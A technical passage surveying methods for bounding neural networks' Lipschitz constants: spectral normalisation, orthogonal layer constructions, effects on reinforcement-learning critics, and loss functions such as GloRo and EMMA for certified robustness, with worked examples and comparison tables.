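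In experiments by Miyato and colleagues, spectral normalisation reached an Inception score of 7.42 on CIFAR-10, against 6.68 for the gradient penalty with the Wasserstein loss and 6.41 for weight clipping, all with the same small convolutional network. Real images score 11.24. Spectral normalisation also worked at high learning rates where the gradient penalty failed, and it was significantly faster. A penalty that pushes weight matrices towards orthogonality scored 7.40 on CIFAR-10 and did slightly better than spectral normalisation on another dataset with the same number of updates.

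### The norm of a convolution

A convolution slides a small kernel over the image and applies the same weights at every position. The kernel has four dimensions: output channels, input channels, height $h$ and width $w$. For spectral normalisation, Miyato and colleagues reshape the kernel into a matrix, with one row per output channel and one column for every combination of input channel and kernel position, and divide by the norm of that matrix. Brau and colleagues inaccurately describe the method as dividing by the norm of the whole convolution.

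The reshaped matrix $R$ describes what happens to one patch of the image. Patches overlap, so with a stride of 1 (the kernel moves one pixel at a time) each pixel can appear in up to $hw$ of them. The squared lengths of all patches therefore add up to at most $hw\,\|x\|^2$, and

$$\|R\| \;\le\; \|\text{convolution}\| \;\le\; \sqrt{hw}\,\|R\|.$$

The left side holds because an image that is blank outside one patch is stretched by at least as much as $R$ stretches that patch. For a 3×3 kernel, the reshaped norm can be as small as a third of the true norm. For example, a kernel with nine weights of 1/3 has a reshaped norm of 1, but on a large uniform image every output away from the edges is three times the input.

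Miyato and colleagues note that stride and padding affect the norm, but they treat the difference as a fixed factor when it depends on the weights. For example, there is no difference for a 3×3 kernel with a single non-zero weight.

The gap between the norm of a reshaped kernel and the norm of its convolution can multiply across layers. The standard discriminator in "Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks" has four 3×3 convolutions with stride 1, where the convolution's norm is at most 3 times the reshaped norm. It also has three 4×4 convolutions with stride 2, where the factor is at most 2 because each pixel appears in at most four patches. Even with perfect estimates of every reshaped norm, the proven bound for the network is $3^4 \times 2^3 = 648$ instead of 1. The true constant may be much lower, and the difference hardly matters for generating images, but assuming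 $L = 1$ could make a certified radius hundreds of times too large. The remedy is to run the norm estimate on the convolution itself, as Scaman and Virmaux do.

### What each method guarantees

A gradient penalty guarantees nothing about inputs that training did not sample. In a GAN, even the sampled region moves as the generator changes, so the critic can become steep again in places that the penalty covered earlier. *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that standard methods failed to enforce the Lipschitz constraint in their experiments, while the paper's own method, based on optimal transport, enforced it effectively. After training, a safety critic faces a harder test than a GAN critic, because a planner or an attacker that searches for inputs with a good score may go far outside the sampled region and will tend to find places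 where the score rises steeply.

Spectral normalisation limits the slope everywhere, including at inputs unlike any in the training data, as long as the norm estimates are accurate. Miyato and colleagues used one round of power iteration per update and found that the true norms of their normalised, reshaped matrices mostly stayed between 1 and 1.05. Over seven layers, norms of 1.05 would multiply to 1.41.

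Conversely, the network may become much flatter than intended. In the two-neuron example of the previous section, each matrix had norm 2 but the function had a Lipschitz constant of 1. Spectral normalisation halves both matrices, so the constant falls to 1/4, although the limit was 1. In deeper networks it can fall much further. A critic that has to produce scores between −1 and 1 over short distances may then be unable to do so. Multiplying the final output by a fixed number restores the range but, like any rescaling, leaves the certified radius unchanged.

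### Evidence from reinforcement-learning critics

In reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the total future reward after taking an action in a given state. Safety critics often learn the same way, with future failures in place of rewards, so findings about ordinary critics are useful for them too.

*Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues, 2021) applied spectral normalisation to agents that play Atari games, normalising only the layer before the output. On 54 games, this raised the mean score of an agent called C51 from 779% to 1,073% of the human level, and the median from 182% to 248%. Both scores were higher than those of Rainbow, a more complicated agent that adds several improvements to C51.

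Normalising all layers made the agents perform worse. Gogianu and colleagues note that the correct values are often not smooth. In Pong, the same movement can be harmless at one moment and lose the point a moment later, when the ball is close to the paddle. The same problem arises for a safety critic near a point of no return.

To test whether smoothness explained the gains from spectral normalisation, one study trained 2,400 agents on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and recorded the steepest slope of each critic over 100,000 steps of play. Normalising some layers often left the network no smoother, and sometimes steeper, but performance still improved. The link between smoothness and score was strong in Space Invaders and absent in Breakout. A carefully tuned gradient penalty, which targets smoothness directly, usually lowered performance and at best made no difference.

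Gogianu and colleagues then looked for an explanation in the training updates. Let $\rho$ be the product of the norms of the normalised layers. Apart from a detail about the bias terms, normalising those layers divides the network's output by $\rho$, which also divides the gradients by $\rho$. They therefore left the network unnormalised and divided only the gradients by $\rho$ before passing them to Adam, a standard optimiser. This recovered the gains from spectral normalisation without constraining the function. It also worked when they used the norms of all hidden layers, although networks with spectral normalisation on all those layers failed to train.

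The result is surprising at first, because Adam already rescales gradients. Its step is roughly $\eta\,v/(\sqrt{s} + \varepsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $v$ is a running average of the gradient, $s$ is a running average of its square, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Dividing every gradient by $\rho$ gives

$$\frac{\eta\,v/\rho}{\sqrt{s}/\rho + \varepsilon} = \frac{\eta\,v}{\sqrt{s} + \rho\,\varepsilon}.$$

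The scaling cancels except in front of $\varepsilon$. If $v$ and $\sqrt{s}$ are both 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the step is $0.91\eta$ with $\rho = 1$ but only $0.5\eta$ with $\rho = 10$. Since $\rho$ tends to grow during training, the steps get smaller over time.

In *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) instead give an explanation based on smoothness. They studied actor-critic agents, in which a second network, the actor, chooses actions and learns by following the critic's slope. With deep networks, the gradients reaching the actor became very large and training often failed. Normalising every layer except the first and last made training stable on nearly all of 15 simulated control tasks. But comparing agents with and without normalisation cannot show which explanation is right, because normalisation changes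 both the slopes and the updates. Each explanation may be right for the agents it was based on, since the Atari agents have no actor that follows the critic's slope.

More recent work bears on the dispute only indirectly. *XQC* (2025) links better performance to critics whose loss is easier to optimise, which fits the account by Gogianu and colleagues, but its evidence comes from other kinds of normalisation. *Modeling quantum neural network gradient with reinforcement learning* (2026) repeats the argument about rescaled gradients to justify spectral normalisation. *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness* (2025) reports gains from normalising both actor and critic, most clearly for networks with one unusual type of activation function.

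*Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (Lee, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on critics in an effort to stop robots from moving jerkily. The paper's own method, PAVE, controls how the critic's slope changes from state to state. In the table, higher returns are better, and lower jerkiness means smoother movement.

| Critic | Return, lunar lander | Return, walker | Jerkiness, lander | Jerkiness, walker |
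|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 228 | 4,834 | 1.81 | 1.99 |
| Spectral normalisation | −970 | 14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 202 | 5,011 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| PAVE | 264 | 5,563 | 0.54 | 1.27 |

The agents with spectral normalisation stopped doing anything useful, which made their movement perfectly smooth. This may be the same failure that Gogianu and colleagues saw when they normalised too many layers. The gradient penalty, which here pushed the slope with respect to the action towards zero, barely reduced jerkiness on the walker and increased it on the lander.

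Flattening a critic's score does not necessarily make the actions steadier. For example, let $Q(s,a) = -(a - 5s)^2$ for a state $s$ and an action $a$. The best action is $5s$, so it moves by 5 for every unit change in the state. Dividing $Q$ by 100 makes the critic a hundred times flatter, but the best action is still $5s$. Lee and colleagues prove that the best action moves by at most $M/\mu$ per unit change in the state, where $M$ bounds how fast the slope with respect to the action changes with the state, and $\mu$ is the least curvature around the best action. In the example, this bound is $10/2 = 5$. Uniform flattening shrinks $M$ and $\mu$ by the same factor, so the bound does not change.

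*POISE* (2026) combines both quantities in a single penalty, which is larger where the critic is flat and the best action can move furthest. Across six simulated tasks, it reduced jerkiness by a factor of 5.9 on average, compared with 2.2 for PAVE. Returns showed no clear change on four tasks, rose by 14% on one and fell by 11% on another. So if a controller picks actions by maximising a critic, a Lipschitz bound on the critic does not limit how abruptly the controller acts.

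### Choosing a method and finding its failures

A gradient penalty alone is not enough to certify a radius. Spectral normalisation can be enough if it covers every layer and uses the norm of the actual convolution, and if Gram iteration confirms the final norms. Many reinforcement-learning critics described as "spectrally normalised" have only one normalised layer. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) normalises the last hidden layer of the critic, and *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) normalises the second. In such critics, the normalisation does not bound the Lipschitz constants of the other layers.

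A gradient penalty suits cases where the score only needs moderate slopes in a region the designer can sample well. It also works for networks whose layers have no convenient norm, since it needs only the gradient of the final output. The designer should check the result by measuring slopes at points outside the training sample and by running an optimiser to search for the steepest point. If the slopes are near 1 on the sampled lines but reach 50 elsewhere, the penalty has failed, even if its training loss is low.

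If the only aim is stable training, Gogianu and colleagues' results suggest trying a larger $\varepsilon$ or rescaled gradients first, because these still allow the critic to be steep where it has to be.

Excessive flatness should be checked separately. If a thorough search finds no slope steeper than 0.01 and the limit is 1, the network is using very little of the steepness it is allowed. Comparing its scores for known safe and known unsafe states shows whether this does any harm. For a controller, smoothness should always be reported alongside task performance. On a simulated humanoid, Lee and colleagues' unconstrained agent had a jerkiness of 0.06 because its output was nearly constant, and its return was 309. With PAVE, the jerkiness rose to 0.76 and the return to 2,894.

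## Networks that meet the bound by construction

A designer can make a network 1-Lipschitz by building it from layers that cannot increase the distance between any two inputs, rather than checking how steep the network has become. Brau and colleagues group the methods by whether they impose the constraint in the training loss, in a formula that produces the weights, or in the optimiser. A penalty in the loss enforces the bound only approximately, while the other two methods can meet it exactly, apart from truncation and rounding errors.

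Most of these methods aim for orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector and so keep the full permitted slope in every direction. A matrix with singular values 1 and 0.1 also has spectral norm 1, but it shrinks some differences tenfold, and three such layers in a row can shrink them a thousandfold.

### Penalties that pull weights towards orthogonality

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the loss for each weight matrix:

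$$R(W) = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. The penalty is zero exactly when $W$ is orthogonal. It equals $\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i(\sigma_i^2-1)^2$, where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, so minimising it raises singular values below 1 and lowers those above 1.

With a suitable step size, a gradient step on the penalty alone replaces each singular value $\sigma$ by $\sigma(3-\sigma^2)/2$. Repeated steps take a value of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. Brau and colleagues point out that this iteration is the same as an algorithm Björck and Bowie published in 1971 for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix.

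In training, however, the penalty competes with the rest of the loss. Suppose a layer has a single weight $w$ and the task loss falls as $w$ grows, so that the total loss is $-w + \frac12(w^2-1)^2$. The minimum is at about $w = 1.19$, and ten such layers in a row would have a Lipschitz constant of nearly 6. A network trained this way still needs a separate upper bound on its Lipschitz constant before anyone can certify a radius.

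### Formulas that turn any parameters into safe weights

A parameterisation computes the weight matrix from free parameters $\theta$, using a formula that returns a matrix that satisfies the bound for every $\theta$. Training differentiates through the formula and updates $\theta$ as usual. After training, the program can compute the weights once and store them.

The Cayley transform is one such formula. It first makes a skew-symmetric matrix, one that changes sign when transposed, by setting $A = \theta - \theta^\top$. The weights are then

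$$W = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}.$$

For example, take

$$\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1.5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This $W$ sends the vector $(3, 4)$ to $(5, 0)$, and both have length 5. $W$ preserves the length of every vector because its columns have length 1 and are perpendicular. In general, $W^\top = (I-A)^{-1}(I+A)$, and $W^\top W = I$ because the factors commute. The inverse always exists because a skew-symmetric matrix cannot have the eigenvalue −1.

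The matrix exponential, $I + A + \frac{A^2}{2} + \frac{A^3}{6} + \dots$, also turns a skew-symmetric matrix into an orthogonal one. For the $A$ above, it gives a rotation by 0.5 radians. A program must truncate the series, so the result may stretch vectors slightly. Stopping after $A$ stretches them by a factor of 1.118, and stopping after $A^2/2$ by 1.008. SOC (skew orthogonal convolution) applies this series to convolutions. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) describes it as using 5 terms in training and 12 afterwards.

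The Björck–Bowie algorithm can be stopped early without breaking the bound if all singular values start at or below 1. They stay there at every iteration, so an unfinished run gives a matrix that shrinks some vectors but stretches none. The technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) gives 3 iterations in training and 15 at inference as typical.

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, avoid both series and inverses. Their method, AOL, divides each column of $\theta$ by a number large enough to keep the spectral norm at or below 1:

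$$W = \theta D, \qquad D_{ii} = \Big(\sum_j |\theta^\top\theta|_{ij}\Big)^{-1/2}.$$

If the columns of $\theta$ are perpendicular, this rescaling only gives each one length 1, and $W$ is orthogonal. Otherwise, $W$ shrinks some vectors. For example, if $\theta$ has rows $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, the singular values of $W$ are 1 and 0.41. Prach and Lampert report that training brings the weights close to orthogonal anyway.

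BRO, the block reflector method of Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, builds an orthogonal matrix from a tall, narrow parameter matrix $V$:

$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

The BRO matrix $W$ is a reflection that reverses every direction spanned by the columns of $V$ and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. With the single column $V = (1, 2)^\top$, the rows of $W$ are $(0.6, -0.8)$ and $(-0.8, -0.6)$. Computing $W$ requires inverting only a matrix as wide as $V$, which is often a half or an eighth of the layer's width. A single BRO layer cannot produce the rotation in the Cayley example, but two reflections in a row can make a rotation. The formula for $W$ is exact, whereas LOT, an earlier method, approximates the inverse square root of a matrix by repeated steps. Lai and colleagues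 found that these steps could fail to produce an orthogonal matrix when they started from a common random initialisation, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

AOL works for matrices of any shape, but the Cayley transform, the exponential and BRO produce only square ones. To change the number of channels with one of these three, a designer can cut rows or columns off the square matrix. A layer that widens the signal can still preserve every length, while one that narrows it has to shrink some vectors but remains 1-Lipschitz.

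### Residual layers

A residual layer adds a correction to its input. Ordinary residual layers can double distances, since both the input and the correction may change by the full amount. The convex potential layer, CPL, subtracts a correction of a special form:

$$f(x) = x - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b).$$

Take two inputs that differ by $\Delta$. ReLU multiplies the difference in each neuron by some number between 0 and 1. If we collect these numbers in a diagonal matrix $S$, the outputs differ by

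$$\Big(I - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}W^\top S W\Big)\Delta.$$

The matrix $W^\top S W$ is symmetric, with eigenvalues between 0 and $\|W\|^2$. The matrix in brackets therefore has eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so it cannot increase the norm of $\Delta$.

CPL still needs the spectral norm of $W$, which implementations underestimate because they use power iteration. If the estimate is 3% too low, the layer can stretch distances by up to 13%. SLL avoids this problem by replacing $\|W\|^2$ with an upper bound similar to AOL's. Sandwich layers place the activation between two matrices and use a Cayley transform to choose them together, so that each layer satisfies the LipSDP inequality described earlier.

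### Activations that keep the slope

ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it is flat for negative inputs. If half the neurons in a layer are off, a difference between two inputs that is spread evenly over all the neurons loses half its squared length. Ten such layers reduce its length to about 1/32, even with orthogonal matrices in between. Later layers cannot recover this loss, because no layer may increase the distance between two inputs.

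The absolute value shows the loss in its simplest form. It has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, and a network can compute it as $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Both weight matrices have spectral norm $\sqrt2$, and dividing each by $\sqrt2$ to meet the bound reduces the network's output to $|x|/2$.

GroupSort, which Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed in 2019, divides the neurons into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only reorders the values, so the vector's length doesn't change. The usual version, called MinMax or MaxMin, sorts pairs, turning $(1, 3)$ into $(3, 1)$ and leaving $(3, 1)$ unchanged.

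Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead take the absolute value of a chosen share of the channels and leave the others unchanged. With a share of one half, this is as expressive as MinMax. Rotating the pair $(x_1, x_2)$ by 45 degrees gives the coordinates $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$. Taking the absolute value of the first and rotating back gives the maximum and the minimum. In their tests, a share of three quarters worked slightly better than one half or all. Another option, from *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), is a zigzag function shaped like the letter N. According to the paper, 1-Lipschitz networks generally seem to have more trouble fitting the training data than generalising, which makes wasted slope a significant drawback.

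ReLU does less harm inside CPL because the layer also adds its input directly to the output. With one neuron, a weight of 1 and no bias, the layer computes $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = -|x|$, which has a slope of magnitude 1 on both sides of zero. Even so, Prach and colleagues got better results when they alternated CPL layers with MaxMin.

### Why convolutions are harder

Making a convolution's kernel orthogonal as a matrix does not make the convolution orthogonal, because neighbouring patches overlap. Hu and colleagues state that a single-channel convolution, on an image that wraps round at its edges, preserves all lengths only when its kernel has one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, flips the sign of every pixel.

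A one-dimensional kernel with several non-zero weights generally cannot give an orthogonal convolution, which needs every shifted copy of the kernel to be perpendicular to the original. If we shift a copy until only its first non-zero weight overlaps the original's last one, the inner product is the product of those two weights, so it is not zero. This argument fails when the kernel is about as large as the image, because the copies then overlap on the other side too. For example, the kernel $(2/3, 2/3, -1/3)$ preserves all lengths on a ring of three pixels. The theorem as printed omits this exception, but it hardly matters for a 3×3 kernel on a normal image.

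A convolution with many channels can be orthogonal in more ways, because it can mix channels as well as positions. BCOP builds a $k \times k$ kernel from $2k - 1$ matrices that it orthogonalises with the Björck–Bowie algorithm. Cayley, LOT and BRO convolutions use the Fourier transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of waves. A convolution that wraps round at the edges acts on each frequency separately, multiplying the channels by a small matrix, and it is orthogonal if all those matrices are.

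The drawback is the number of matrices, one for each frequency. A 32×32 feature map has 1,024 frequencies, and the program must orthogonalise the matrices for about half of them (the rest follow by symmetry). Converting the matrices back to a spatial kernel would give one as large as the image, so the program keeps working with frequencies after training and transforms the signal twice in each layer. With 256 channels, each layer stores about 67 million numbers, against 590,000 for an ordinary 3×3 kernel.

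Wrapping also mixes the left edge of a picture with the right. Lai and colleagues therefore pad the input with zeros and usually crop the output. Cropping slightly shortens the output vector but cannot break the bound.

### Optimisers that keep the weights orthogonal

LipNeXt does without a formula for the weights. It starts from orthogonal matrices and changes them only by rotations. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight matrix $X$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the basic update is

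$$X \leftarrow X\exp(-\eta A), \qquad A = \tfrac12\big(X^\top G - G^\top X\big).$$

The matrix $A$ is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. A plain gradient step, $X - \eta G$, would generally not preserve orthogonality.

LipNeXt combines this update with Adam, which divides each entry by a running estimate of its size. This is harmless if Adam works on the skew-symmetric matrix, since mirrored entries have the same size. The paper's printed algorithm instead applies Adam to a projected gradient that is generally not skew-symmetric, so an implementation based on it needs to convert the gradient to skew-symmetric form before applying Adam.

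Because each step is small, a few terms of the exponential series are enough. When the Frobenius norm of the update is below 0.05, LipNeXt stops after the squared term. For a 2×2 rotation of that size, this stretches vectors by at most about 2 parts in 10 million. Since the error always lengthens vectors, it accumulates and could reach 0.2% after 10,000 steps. To correct this, the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per epoch.

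Averaging the weights over time, a common way to steady training, can also cause problems because the average of two rotations may not be a rotation. For example, the average of a quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right is the zero matrix. LipNeXt instead returns to an earlier set of weights and applies half of the total rotation since then.

This optimiser works on square matrices and cannot handle convolution kernels directly, so LipNeXt doesn't use them. Each block adds a learned map of positions to the image and mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix. It then shifts one sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions, undoes the mixing, and applies a second orthogonal matrix and the absolute-value activation. Information spreads further with each block. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy was 85.0% with this design, 62.2% without shifts and 79.0%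 when every channel was shifted. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel erases information about where features were.

### Memory, training time and inference speed

In 2024, Prach and colleagues compared seven constructions in the same convolutional architecture, at sizes from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, on one A100 graphics processor. Newer designs outperform those models, but the differences in computing requirements still apply because they follow from the constructions' formulas.

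| Layer | Training, compared with an ordinary convolution | Inference with stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| AOL | Similar for small models, slower for large ones | Same as an ordinary convolution |
| BCOP | Much slower, more memory | Same as an ordinary convolution |
| CPL | Slightly slower | Two convolutions |
| SLL | Similar for small models, slower for large ones | Two convolutions |
| SOC | About three times slower | About a dozen convolutions |
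| Cayley | Much slower, memory grows with image size | Fourier transforms, about as fast as CPL |
| LOT | Much slower, largest model exceeded 80 GB | Fourier transforms, about half as fast as Cayley |

SOC is slow at inference because its result cannot be stored as a small kernel, so the program has to apply the series to every input. Prach and colleagues also considered accuracy and recommended CPL for most purposes, SOC when computing power is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when inference speed is critical.

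BRO made the Fourier approach more efficient. In one comparison, Lai and colleagues fitted 12 BRO layers into memory that held only 6 Cayley layers or 2 LOT layers. By their formulas, BRO uses slightly more memory per layer than Cayley, so its advantage over Cayley must come from something the formulas omit, perhaps the narrow parameter matrix.

LipNeXt reduced training time much further for a given network size. On a machine with eight H100 processors, a LipNeXt network with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes to train for one pass through ImageNet. BRONet, which Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers, took 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters. LipNeXt's layers need only real matrix multiplications and shifts, which run well in 16-bit arithmetic, while BRONet needs complex numbers at higher precision. LipNeXt's optimiser adds at most five matrix multiplications per weight update.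 The larger network size also increased certified accuracy.

### Training an ordinary network until its bound is tight

In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues instead leave the weight matrices unconstrained and train the network to keep the product of its layers' norms below a target $L^*$. This product is usually a loose upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but they argue that training can tighten it because many different sets of weights give nearly the same function.

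In a ReLU network, for example, we can double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing the function. In the two-neuron example with a layer product of 4, such rescaling reduces the product to the true Lipschitz constant of 1. On a small MNIST network, Kuang and colleagues reduced the product from 26.8 to 21.9 in 31 seconds by rescaling alone. ECLipsE, the semidefinite method, reached 17.9 but took almost five minutes.

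These networks replace ReLU with a pair of functions, so each input $x$ becomes $(\cos x, \sin x)$. The slopes are $-\sin x$ and $\cos x$, whose squares add up to 1, so the pair preserves the length of small changes in $x$. It also makes biases unnecessary, which removes another source of looseness in the bound. With biases, a network can compute $\sin(x) + \sin(x + \pi)$, which is zero everywhere although the product of its layer norms is 2. The pair expresses the same function as $0\cdot\cos x + 0\cdot\sin x$, for which the product is also zero.

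Training minimises the loss plus $\mu$ times the layer product. From time to time, it multiplies $\mu$ by the ratio of the current product to the limit $L^*$, so $\mu$ doubles when the product is twice the limit. The product can still end up above the limit, so the designer has to keep a version of the network that meets it. The guarantee holds for that version if the norms are accurate.

Both tests of this method used only MNIST. In the first, which compared it with Sandwich, AOL, CPL and SLL, it had the lowest training loss at seven of ten limits between 10 and 100, and CPL had the lowest at the three tightest. At a limit of 100, ordinary ReLU networks trained in the same way also beat all four alternatives, so part of the gain comes from the training rule. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method, so the lower loss made little practical difference. The benefit was clearer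 in the second test, which involved compressing and reconstructing digits with a limit of 1. The method's error was 12 to 24% below that of principal component analysis, the standard linear baseline, which none of the other constrained networks clearly beat.

### Choosing a construction

For a small critic that takes a robot's state or an embedding as input, Cayley layers with MinMax activations are a good default. The matrices are small enough to invert with little compute during training, and once the resulting weights are stored, the network runs about as fast as an ordinary one.

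For camera images, AOL suits a filter that must respond quickly, because the resulting layer is an ordinary convolution. CPL is a reasonable choice if there is time for two convolutions per layer, but the designer should recompute its norms with an upper bound after training. LipNeXt is the better starting point for a large image classifier if the designer can adopt its whole architecture.

Training against the layer product is worth trying for dense autoencoders, which benefited most clearly in the MNIST tests. Those tests give little reason to prefer it for classifiers. A Parseval penalty is the easiest method to add to existing code, but it suits only components that need no certificate or whose bound the designer will compute separately.

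## Training for certified robustness and the accuracy reached

A network can meet a Lipschitz bound exactly and still have certified radii too small to be useful. If a 1-Lipschitz classifier scores the right class only 0.01 above the runner-up, the certified radius is about 0.007, equivalent to changing one pixel by less than two grey levels. Training has to move the decision boundary away from the data, and the choice of loss largely determines how well it does this.

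### Losses that ask for a margin

Let the margin $M$ be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so that $M$ is negative when the classifier is wrong. An image counts towards certified robust accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ if $M > \sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon$, where $L$ is the network's Lipschitz constant. For a 1-Lipschitz network and the usual radius of 36/255, the margin has to exceed about 0.2.

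The hinge loss penalises any shortfall directly:

$$\max(0,\ \sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon - M).$$

With a target of 0.2, an image with a margin of 0.15 has a loss of 0.05, and an image with a margin of 0.3 has no loss. An image therefore stops affecting training once its certificate reaches the chosen radius.

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy instead. It converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. An ordinary network can reduce this loss by making all its scores larger, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't. The usual remedy is to subtract an offset $m$ from the correct class's score and divide all scores by a temperature $t$ before the softmax. With two classes, and the result multiplied by $t$, the loss becomes

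$$t\,\log\!\big(1 + e^{(m-M)/t}\big).$$

This is a smooth version of the hinge loss, and it approaches $\max(0, m - M)$ as $t$ goes to zero. The offset $m$ sets the target margin, typically $\sqrt2 L\varepsilon$, and the temperature $t$ determines how strongly training keeps raising margins that already exceed the target. If the target is 0.2 and an image has a margin of 0.3, the gradient that raises the margin is 40% of its maximum at $t = 0.25$ and practically zero at $t = 0.01$. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce ordinary accuracy.

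### GloRo's extra class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built the certificate into the classifier itself. Their method, GloRo, adds an extra class that means "not certified". Let $j$ be the class with the highest score, and let $K_{ij}$ be an upper bound on how fast the gap between $j$ and another class $i$ can change. The extra class gets the score

$$f_\bot(x) = \max_{i \ne j}\ \{f_i(x) + \varepsilon K_{ij}\}.$$

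The classifier raises the score of every other class by the most that class could gain on the top-scoring class within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the input. If the top-scoring class still has the highest score, no change to the input of size $\varepsilon$ or less can alter the decision. Otherwise, the classifier selects an extra class that represents abstaining.

For example, suppose a road camera's classifier produces the scores below.

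| Class | Score | $K_{ij}$ | Raised score, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | Raised score, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 3.0 | – | – | – |
| Pedestrian | 2.2 | 2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Vehicle | 1.5 | 6 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Abstain | – | – | 2.7 | 3.3 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, "clear road" has the highest score, 3.0 against 2.7, so the decision is certified. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the classifier abstains. The switch happens at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, where the vehicle score can reach the "clear road" score. The pedestrian score starts closer to "clear road" but would need a distance of 0.4 to reach it, because its gap can shrink only a third as fast as the vehicle's.

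GloRo trains with ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged set of classes, and the extra class is never the correct answer. In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, adding the extra class lowers the probability of "clear road" from 60% to 41%, which raises the loss from 0.51 to 0.88. Training can reduce the loss by raising the winning score, lowering the vehicle score or making the network less steep, since $K_{ij}$ depends on the weights. Leino and colleagues got better results from a variant that weights correctness and robustness separately.

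On CIFAR-10, the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was about 12 million after ordinary training and 15.8 after GloRo training. A search for steep slopes in the GloRo network found one of 11.0, so no valid bound could be lower than that. Tightening the bound to 11.0 would have raised certified accuracy only from 58% to about 64%.

Local bounds can be smaller than global ones, but Leino and colleagues proved that any finite set of points certified with local constants can also be certified with the global constant of some other classifier. If local constants certify the points at radius $\varepsilon$, any two points with different labels are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. The other classifier can then have its boundary midway between them and a score that grows with slope 1 away from the boundary, so its global constant certifies every point at the same radius. The proof does not show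 that training will find such a classifier.

A safety filter can use abstention to trigger a fallback controller. Abstaining also prevents sudden label reversals between nearby inputs. If a classifier outputs a label only when it can certify a radius of $\varepsilon/2$, two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other can never get different labels, because their midpoint lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of both and would need both labels.

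### Many classes and limited room for margins

GloRo's extra class reflects only the competing class closest to overtaking the predicted one. This causes trouble when there are many classes, because training against that competitor can let another take its place. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, tracked which class scored second-highest for each training image. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, this class changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of images during the first 100 epochs, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

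Their loss, EMMA, raises the scores of all rivals at once:

$$-\log \frac{e^{f_y}}{\sum_i e^{f_i + \tilde\varepsilon_i K_{yi}}}.$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, and $\tilde\varepsilon_i$ is the radius currently certified against class $i$, kept between 0 and $\varepsilon$. In the road example with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the pedestrian score rises to 2.8. The vehicle score rises only to 3.0, equal to the winning score, because its certified radius is 0.25. If a rival is ahead of the correct class, $\tilde\varepsilon_i$ is zero and the rival's score is unchanged. EMMA therefore trains first for correct classification, then for more robustness as the margins grow. The program has to treat $\tilde\varepsilon_i$ as a constant when differentiating, because otherwise the rival's score would cancel out.

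Replacing GloRo's loss with EMMA raised certified accuracy from 28.8% to 30.3% on Tiny-ImageNet but only from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10. The larger gain on Tiny-ImageNet fits the explanation that GloRo's loss works less well when there are many classes.

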